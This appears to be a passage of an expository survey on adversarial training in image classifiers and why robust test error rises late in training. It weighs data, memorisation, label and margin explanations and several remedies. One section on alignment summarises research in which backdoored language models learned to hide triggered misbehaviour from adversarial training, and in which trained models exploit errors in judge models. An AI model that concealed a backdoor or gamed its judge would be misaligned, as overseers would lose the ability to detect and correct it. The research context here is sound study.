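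These low rates are averages over everyday use, and most everyday requests look nothing like an attack, so we can infer little from them about how often a nurse who asks about fatal doses gets a refusal. The classifiers also leave the model's own refusals unchanged, so the figures don't measure how much helpfulness a model loses from adversarial training.

### Worst-case training as an alignment proposal

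AI alignment researchers became interested in worst-case training because good average behaviour may not be enough for a powerful system. Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that such a system could do irreversible damage through a single failure that is rare or appears only in new situations. He was more concerned with malign failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something harmful, than with ordinary incompetence.

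His version of adversarial training needs an overseer that can recognise catastrophic behaviour. An adversary searches for inputs that cause such behaviour, and training corrects the system on whatever the adversary finds. Any input may count as an attack, so the size of a change is no longer limited.

The main objection is that the adversary has to find every kind of failure, because any one it misses could cause a catastrophe. Christiano raised this problem himself, with an example in which finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. A year of searching would then find about 24 failures, and a thousand times as much searching would add only about ten. A system in wide use encounters far more situations than any search can cover, so it would eventually run into some of the failures the search missed.

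A proof would avoid the search, and Christiano listed certified defences and Reluplex as work in this direction. Wong and Kolter could certify their networks because "the prediction stays the same within this radius" is easy to write as a formula, but nobody has a comparable formula for "never does anything catastrophic". Christiano hoped the adversary could instead search a larger, easier set of attacks, including some that could never happen. Wong and Kolter's relaxation uses the same idea.

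Robustness also matters for systems that supervise other systems. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, points out that many alignment proposals use one model to judge or train another. If the judge has exploitable errors, training may reward the other model for exploiting them. Even systems with high average skill can have such errors. In Go, an adversary beat the superhuman program KataGo in 97% of games, despite being trained with less than 14% as much computation.

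Adversarial training can also hide a failure instead of removing it. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave whenever a particular trigger appeared in the text. They then adversarially trained the models on other inputs that provoked the same behaviour. The models stopped misbehaving on those inputs but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared, because they had learned to recognise it more precisely.

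## Does worst-case training cause overfitting? The argument premise by premise

Late in adversarial training, robust error on test images rises, while ordinary training on the same data rarely shows anything similar. Certified training might have shown whether the worst-case objective is to blame, but it mostly underfits. The case against the objective has to rest on an argument with four premises:

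1. Being right everywhere within a region around each input takes more data and a larger network than being right at the input itself.
2. A large network can still drive its worst-case training loss very low.
3. Late in training, it does so by memorising individual images.
4. This memorisation makes the network easier to attack on new images, though it does little harm to clean accuracy.

A shortage of data can explain why robust error is higher on test images than on training images, but that gap could open early and then stay constant. Explaining why robust test error rises during training also requires the premises that the model memorises training data and that this memorisation does harm.

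### Sample size in a Gaussian model

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared in 2018 how many examples clean and robust accuracy require. In their model, each input has $d$ numbers and a label $y$ that is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g$$

The class centre $\theta$ has length about $\sqrt d$, so a typical entry has size about 1. The noise $g$ is Gaussian with variance one in every entry, and $\sigma$ is at most a small multiple of $d^{1/4}$. The learner multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results to get $w$, and predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$.

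With $d = 10^8$, about the number of colour values in a 33-megapixel photograph, and $\sigma = 50$, each entry of $w$ contains fifty times as much noise as signal after a single training example. The classifier is still almost always right. On a new input with label +1, the score averages 100 million with a standard deviation of about 25 million, so its sign is wrong about three times in 100,000. The noise in $w$ is unrelated to the noise in the new input, so most of it cancels in the sum.

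An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25 lowers the score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute entries of $w$, so their contributions add up instead of cancelling. The absolute entries average about 40, so the score falls by about a billion, ten times its mean, and the attack practically always succeeds. More training examples reduce the noise in $w$. With about 104 examples, the attack reduces the mean score to zero, and with about 120, the robust error falls to 1%.

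When the radius is too large for one example to be enough, this learner needs a number of examples proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no other method can do much better. With fewer than a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to 50% when $\theta$ is drawn at random. The attacker doesn't need to know the classifier, because the proof uses one fixed perturbation per class.

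The theorem does not give the number of images CIFAR-10 would need. With $d = 3{,}072$ and $\sigma$ reduced to 3.7, the same calculation requires two examples for robustness instead of one. Experiments on real images provide more direct evidence. Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide residual network that fitted its CIFAR-10 training images even under attack, but classified only 47% of test images correctly under attack and about 87% without one. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy as they added training images.

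### Data that need no extra examples

The premise about data does not hold for every distribution. In another model by Schmidt and colleagues, each input entry is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class centre slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for clean accuracy, and a linear classifier can again need on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples for robustness. But an attack with a radius below 1 cannot change the sign of any entry. If the classifier first rounds each entry to +1 or −1, the attack has no effect and one example is enough for robustness too.

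On MNIST, whose pixels are nearly binary, a rounding layer gave close to the best robustness known at the time for a radius of 0.1. So the worst-case objective raises the amount of data needed only when the data contain many weak clues that an attacker can reverse.

Generated images provide another reason for caution. The generators learned from the CIFAR-10 training images, so training a generator and then a classifier is a single learning algorithm applied to those images, and the lower bound covers every learning algorithm. If robust networks had already been at such a limit, generated images could not have helped as much as they did. At least part of the apparent shortage of data was therefore a failure to make full use of the data available.

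Rice and colleagues' results with unlabelled photographs suggest that extra images also reduce the late rise. Several groups have reported large gains from extra images, so this is the best-replicated remedy. It directly affects the premise about data, and it also makes memorisation harder because the network sees each image less often.

### Network size

In 2022, Binghui Li and colleagues proved that network size can also be an obstacle. For some distributions, the number of weights a robust classifier needs grows exponentially with the number of input values, even though the classes are well separated. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) extended the result to distributions on which a moderately sized network can be accurate on clean inputs.

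They also proved that a much smaller network can appear robust on its training data. Let $f_{\text{clean}}$ be an accurate but vulnerable classifier, and let $B_i$ be the attacker's region around training image $i$. Then define

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } x \text{ lies in } B_i \text{ for some } i \\ f_{\text{clean}}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This classifier has no robust error on the training data. On new images, it is as accurate as $f_{\text{clean}}$ but also as vulnerable. Encoding the regions takes roughly $n \times d$ additional weights for $n$ training images, up to logarithmic factors, so memorising regions can be exponentially easier than learning a robust rule.

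The lower bound shows only that difficult distributions exist, and nobody has shown that photographs form one. The construction is more relevant because it proves that a model can have low worst-case training loss and good clean accuracy but no robustness on new images. It does not show that training finds such a model, or that robustness would first improve and then decline.

### Fitting random labels under attack

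How low a real network can drive its worst-case training loss depends partly on its size. Li and Li trained WideResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. The narrowest classified 64.2% of attacked training images correctly, compared with 97.4% for one five times as wide and 99.6% for one ten times as wide. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, small networks gave the same answer for every image, while larger ones reached 99.5% accuracy.

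Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*. They gave CIFAR-10 images random labels and trained a WRN-28-10 against attacks of 8/255. With TRADES, the network reached almost 100% training accuracy on both clean and attacked images. Random labels contain no pattern, so it must have memorised the images and the regions around them. Weight decay, dropout and data augmentation made little difference.

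PGD training on the same random labels failed to converge. Dong and colleagues attribute this to unstable gradients. A small change in the weights can move the worst point elsewhere in the region, which changes the gradient abruptly. TRADES avoids this problem at the start because its clean loss dominates, so the network learns the unaltered images before it learns to resist attacks on them. When Dong and colleagues started PGD training with the clean loss and gradually replaced it with the attacked loss, the network fitted the random labels too.

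So the premise about fitting holds for large networks, but robust overfitting does not require near-perfect fitting. Rice and colleagues saw robust overfitting at every width they tried, including widths too small for the network to fit all its attacked training images.

### The images behind the rise

Dong and colleagues trained two networks from different random starting weights and ranked all the training images by their loss under attack. The rankings had a Kendall coefficient of 0.85, which means they put about 92% of image pairs in the same order. Difficulty therefore depends mostly on the image, at least for networks of similar designs.

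*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* examines these difficult images using 60 networks per design, trained with six methods. It calls an image robustly unlearnable for a design if all 60 networks misclassify it under attack when each is at its most robust. Of the 50,000 images, 5,217 were robustly unlearnable for a ResNet-18 but only 1,559 for a WRN-34-10, so a larger network can learn many of the images that a smaller one cannot.

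The same work then replaced up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones, using a ResNet-18. The late decline in test robustness grew with the share of unlearnable images. This is better evidence than a correlation because the experiment changed the suspected cause.

Across network designs, however, the number of unlearnable images does not predict how much robust error rises. A WRN-28-10 has 1,697 such images, a third as many as a ResNet-18. Yet robust error under ten-step PGD rose by 8.2 points in Rice and colleagues' WRN-28-10 and by 7.7 points in Dong and colleagues' ResNet-18. Perhaps the larger network memorises the remaining images more thoroughly.

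Chaojian Yu and colleagues seemed to find the opposite in 2022. They removed groups of images from adversarial training and traced robust overfitting to images whose loss under attack was already small. When they stopped the network from fitting these images further, most of the overfitting disappeared. The findings are compatible if many of these images had been hard earlier in training, since a hard image also has a low loss once the network has memorised it. But easy images have low losses too, and pushing those losses towards zero might also harm robustness. One could distinguish these possibilities by taking the images with low loss late in training and sorting them by their loss at the most robust checkpoint.

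### Labels that are wrong only under attack

Dong and colleagues argue that hard images are harmful to learn because of their labels. Adversarial training requires full confidence in "cat" everywhere within the radius, even where an ambiguous cat has become closer to a dog. A label that is correct for the original photograph may therefore act as noise for its attacked copies. Another group, led by Chengyu Dong, made a similar argument in 2022, attributing the noise to a mismatch between the label an attacked image inherits and the probabilities it should have.

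Fitting noise is an old explanation for overfitting. More and colleagues prove a version for regression with squared error. If the labels have noise variance $s^2$, the clean training error is $\hat R$, and the model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the gap between robust test error and robust training error is at least

$$s^2 - \big(\sqrt{\hat R} + L\epsilon\big)^2$$

With $s^2 = 0.25$, $\hat R = 0.04$ and $L\epsilon = 0.1$, the gap is at least 0.16. In ordinary training, where the radius is zero, the bound rises to 0.21, so noise in the original labels would produce a gap there too. Noise can explain why adversarial training behaves differently only if it comes from the attack, as in the account of Dong and colleagues.

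The proposed remedy, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each image. After each pass, the new average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest prediction. The training loss includes a penalty for predictions that move away from this average. The network can still give an uncertain prediction for an ambiguous image, even though the label assigns all the probability to one class.

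The table compares it with other remedies on a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Label smoothing lowers the target confidence by the same amount for every image. In co-teaching, two networks select low-loss images for each other. Self-adaptive training gradually replaces labels with the network's own predictions. The distillation method uses predictions from teacher networks and averages the student's weights over time.

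| Training | Best robust error | Final robust error | Rise (points) | Final clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 52.26% | 58.16% | 5.9 | 15.18% |
| with label smoothing | 50.98% | 55.61% | 4.6 | 14.84% |
| with co-teaching | 50.40% | 51.51% | 1.1 | 17.78% |
| with self-adaptive training | 49.79% | 50.27% | 0.5 | 18.14% |
| with distillation and averaged weights | 49.58% | 50.17% | 0.6 | 14.74% |
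| with temporal ensembling | 49.41% | 50.38% | 1.0 | 17.21% |

Dong and colleagues claim better robustness than all the alternatives, but at the final checkpoint self-adaptive training and distillation are slightly more robust under AutoAttack. Label smoothing is the more informative comparison. It removes little of the rise, so lowering confidence on every image is apparently not enough. The successful methods either adjust the target for each image or leave out the difficult images.

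The distillation experiments support the same conclusion. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* uses five distillation methods to compare a teacher with an entropy of 0.06 on the unlearnable images and one with an entropy of 1.88. Entropy measures the teacher's uncertainty and ranges from zero to 2.30 for ten classes. Late in training, students' robust error rose by an average of 7.2 points with the confident teacher and 0.5 points with the uncertain one. The two teachers differ in other ways, but across a larger collection, teachers that were more uncertain on difficult images also produced more robust students. A teacher's own robustness was a poor predictor of its students' robustness.

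Soft labels from several independent methods have removed most of the rise while leaving the attack in place. These results affect the premise about memorisation and show that worst-case training does not have to produce such a large rise. They do not prove that the hard labels describe the attacked images incorrectly, because a correct label on an image the network cannot learn would also force it to memorise.

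### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues offer a different account, in which the network loses features that several classes share. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so a wheel detector helps to tell a car from a cat but also raises the score for "truck". The network uses such features early in training. Later, it can reduce its training loss further only by removing the score they add to wrong classes, so it relies on features that belong to one class.

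To measure this, they calculated how much each feature in the last hidden layer contributes to a class's logit on attacked test images, and compared the contributions between classes. The total similarity fell from 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint to 9.0 at the end of training. After distillation, the two checkpoints differed little. In a normally trained network with otherwise identical settings, similarity was low and hardly changed late in training.

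Wei and colleagues' theory does not support the claim that losing shared features causes the overfitting. It uses three classes, each with a feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one more. If every active feature has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, with independent noise, training drops the shared features once the radius exceeds about 0.36. They prove that using these features would still make the true class more likely to score higher than any one other class. At a radius of 0.4, giving shared features the same weight as the others raises this probability from 66% to 71%.

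But a correct prediction has to beat both rivals at once. The shared features lower the probability of that from 66% to 57%, so in this example training improves robustness by dropping them. At a radius of 0.2, they raise robust accuracy from 88% to 92%, and training keeps them. The theorem about training also uses the average loss over the whole distribution, as if data were unlimited, so it cannot describe overfitting to a finite sample. The measured decline in similarity may well be real, but it could be a result of memorisation rather than its cause.

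### Why clean accuracy survives

Li and Li's classifier with memorised regions gives one reason why memorisation can leave clean accuracy intact. Those regions are so small that new images almost never fall inside them. An explanation of how memorisation makes robustness worse needs a mechanism that also affects the network outside those regions.

Suppose each image has one signal value, equal to +1 or −1 according to the label, and 400 random background values with a typical size of 0.1. A linear classifier with a weight of 1 on the signal and 0 on the background has a margin of 1 on every image, and a worst-case margin of 0.9 at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. Suppose the classifier then memorises one difficult training image by giving each background value a weight of 0.03, with signs that match that image. This adds about 0.96 to the image's margin. On new images the background contributions mostly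 cancel, with a standard deviation of only 0.06, so clean accuracy does not fall. But an attacker can now push all 400 background values in the harmful direction, which lowers the worst-case margin on new images from 0.9 to −0.3.

Li and Li prove that something like this happens when a two-layer network trains on images made of patches, one with the signal and the others with noise. The network first learns part of the signal. The attack removes nearly all of the signal from the training images, so their loss stays high, and learning more of the signal does little to reduce it. The network then memorises the noise in each image. It ends with almost no clean test error and almost no robust training error, but a robust test error of at least about 50%.

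*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* proves a related result in which overfitting depends on the data and is not intrinsic to adversarial training. If the network can represent the signal in every training image, it learns that signal and becomes robust on new images, but if even a small fraction of the images carry a signal it cannot represent, it memorises noise and robustness fails.

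Both theorems assume that the attack during training changes only the patch with the signal, so it cannot alter the memorised noise. Real training has no such restriction. In the example with 400 background values, an attack on the whole training image would lower the margin by 1.2 through the background, more than the 0.96 that memorisation added. Worst-case training would then discourage this kind of memorisation. Real networks fit their training images even under attacks on the whole image, so they must memorise in some other way, perhaps with nonlinear regions like those in Li and Li's construction.

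Li and Li's simulation is weaker evidence than it looks. They report 98.5% clean test accuracy and 17.5% robust test accuracy, but in the listed settings the signal and the ℓ2 attack both have length 10. An attack of that size can erase the signal completely, so no classifier could exceed 50% accuracy under attack.

### Maximum margins without noise

Konstantin Donhauser and colleagues showed in 2021 that fitting the training data completely can hurt robustness even when every label is correct. This can happen in a small regression problem where the true rule is $y = x_1$ and the only training example is (1, 1) with the value 1. Ordinary gradient descent, starting from zero, raises both weights equally to 0.5.

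New inputs have two independent Gaussian values with variance one, and an attacker may change $x_2$, which is irrelevant to the true value, by up to 0.5. The expected squared errors are:

| Both weights | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

Clean error falls throughout training, but error under attack falls and then rises, as in robust overfitting. The last stage of fitting reduces clean error only slightly, while the growing weight on $x_2$ gives the attacker more influence over the prediction. Stopping early or penalising large weights avoids this rise in error under attack.

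The example uses ordinary training, though. Training against the same attack would bring the loss to zero only at the weights of the true rule, (1, 0), so worst-case training would prevent overfitting in this case.

Donhauser and colleagues' result for classification is closer to the problem. They trained linear classifiers to resist attacks, using noise-free data with many input values relative to the number of examples. Without a penalty on the weights, training converges to the classifier with the largest worst-case margin on the training set. A penalised classifier that stopped short of this solution had a lower robust error on new data. This supports the premise that fully fitting the training data can harm robustness, even without noisy labels. We cannot infer from the results for linear models how much of the rise in robust error in deep networks has the same cause.

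This is consistent with the classical view that large margins protect against overfitting. Classical theory puts an upper limit on test error that falls as the margin grows, but it does not guarantee that the classifier with the largest minimum margin has the lowest test error. The ten-example dataset from the section on margins illustrates this. If the true label depends only on the sign of the first value, all ten labels are correct, but a single example close to the boundary makes the classifier with the largest minimum margin give the irrelevant second value twice as much weight as the first.

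Margins did not reliably predict robust generalisation in deep networks either. Dong and colleagues tested two measures based on the size of the weights divided by the margin, and a third based on the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. None reliably predicted the gap between robust training and test accuracy. Networks trained on random labels sometimes looked simpler than networks trained on true labels. The flatness of the loss with respect to the weights predicted the gap better.

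### An attacker that targets the margin

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, dispute that the worst case is the problem. They argue that the usual attack maximises the wrong quantity. Suppose one change to an input makes a network give the true class a probability of 10.1% and each of nine others slightly less. The cross-entropy is 2.29, but the prediction is still correct. Another change gives the true class 49% and one rival 51%. The cross-entropy is only 0.71, but the prediction is wrong. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first change, even though only the second causes an error.

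Even with a linear classifier, the perturbation that maximises cross-entropy can leave the prediction correct when another allowed perturbation would change it. Robey and colleagues use three classes with logits $(-x_2, -x_1, x_1)$, an input of (0, −1) from the first class, and an ℓ2 radius of 0.8. The perturbation with the highest cross-entropy moves the input to (0, −0.2), where the first class still has the largest logit, at 0.2 against 0 for the other two. Moving the input to (0.57, −0.43) gives the third class the largest logit, at 0.57 against 0.43 for the first.

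Their attack, BETA, minimises the logit margin instead. It runs a separate attack towards each wrong class (nine on CIFAR-10) and keeps the image for which the wrong class's logit minus the correct class's is largest. The network still trains on cross-entropy at that image, so the attack and the training have different objectives. Minimising cross-entropy makes sense for training because, suitably scaled, it is an upper bound on the classification error, but maximising an upper bound does not guarantee any errors.

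The table gives robust errors for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

| Training | Ten-step PGD | BETA | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 53.3% to 60.1% | 56.4% to 59.8% | 55.6% to 57.4% |
| TRADES | 52.2% to 57.7% | 55.7% to 59.0% | 56.7% to 58.7% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 54.3% to 54.6% | 55.5% to 55.6% | 55.7% to 55.9% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 50.0% to 51.3% | 53.1% to 54.1% | 54.7% to 54.8% |

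Robust error barely rises with BETA, though with 20 steps it rises by about one point under two of the attacks. The size of the rise with PGD training is less clear from the comparison, since it is 6.8 points under PGD but only 1.8 under APGD. APGD is the stronger attack, so it is odd that it succeeds less often on the final network. Dong and colleagues measured a rise of 5.9 points under AutoAttack, which includes APGD, so robust overfitting in PGD training is hardly an artefact of weak testing.

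Robey and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10 with one small design. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* also reports no overfitting, but it is Robey's doctoral thesis, so it is not an independent replication.

Two-class problems show that the choice of loss cannot be the whole cause. With two classes, cross-entropy always rises as the logit margin falls, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy also minimises the margin, and BETA would choose the same perturbation. Yet robustness still fails in the theorems by Li and Li, by Donhauser and colleagues, and in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, which all concern two classes. These theorems use simplified models, so a direct test would be to train a deep network with PGD to tell cats from dogs. If robust error still rose late in training, the attacker's objective could not be the cause.

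BETA might also prevent overfitting by making the training images harder to fit. Ruling this out would require comparing BETA and PGD training at the same worst-case training loss. If BETA still prevents the rise at equal loss, then low worst-case training loss alone does not cause it, and the premise about memorisation would need revision.

### Perturbing the weights

Adversarial weight perturbation, which Dongxian Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a second attack, this time on the network itself:

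$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|v\| \le \gamma\|\theta\|} \; \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \ell\big(f_{\theta+v}(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

Before each update, the method changes the weights slightly, by $v$, in the direction that most increases the loss on attacked inputs, and calculates the gradient there. In practice, it limits the change separately for each layer. Training with these gradients favours weights around which the loss is flat. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.1 that jumps to 2.0 after a small change in the weights, while another has a loss of 0.2 that rises only to 0.3. Ordinary worst-case training favours the first solution, but weight perturbation favours the second because its loss is lower after the change.

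On CIFAR-10, this reduced the late rise in robust error from about eight percentage points to about one and also improved the best checkpoint. Other groups have since used the method in their own training. Dong and colleagues' comparison of complexity measures supports it independently, because only flatness tracked the robust gap fairly well.

Weight perturbation probably reduces overfitting because memorising a single image depends on precise weights, while a pattern common to many images survives small changes to them. If so, it targets the memorisation described in the argument's premise. The result also counts against blaming worst-case training in general, since weight perturbation adds another worst case to the objective and the network overfits less.

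The optimiser also matters. In Yan and Huang's experiments, Muon nearly removed the late rise seen with SGD on the same data and under the same attack. The result is recent and covers few settings, but it suggests that the objective alone does not determine whether a network overfits.

### The effect of the radius

The best evidence that the worst case matters comes from changing the attack radius. Dong and colleagues found no robust overfitting at small radii, which agrees with Wei and colleagues' results up to 8/255. Both groups saw the effect grow with the attack radius while the images, labels and network stayed the same, so an explanation that ignores the attack cannot account for it.

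But we can't tell from the pattern which account of the attack is right. A larger radius increases the number of examples needed in the Gaussian model, makes the original labels less appropriate, and leaves more images that the network can fit only by memorising them. It may also let a cross-entropy attacker find more harmless changes with high losses.

### The conclusion that survives

"Worst-case training causes overfitting" is too strong as a general claim. Soft labels, weight perturbation and large numbers of generated images all remove most of the late rise in robust test error while still training on attacked images. The objective also doesn't always need more data, as the model with rounded inputs shows.

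A conditional version of the argument fits the evidence better. When a large network trains for a long time on a limited set of images with hard labels, it can resist some attacks on those images only by memorising, which makes it less robust on new ones. The worst-case objective is then a contributing cause, because the effect fades as the radius shrinks. This version would be hard to defend if BETA or Muon, with the same images and hard labels, drove the worst-case training loss as low as PGD training with SGD does without raising robust test error.
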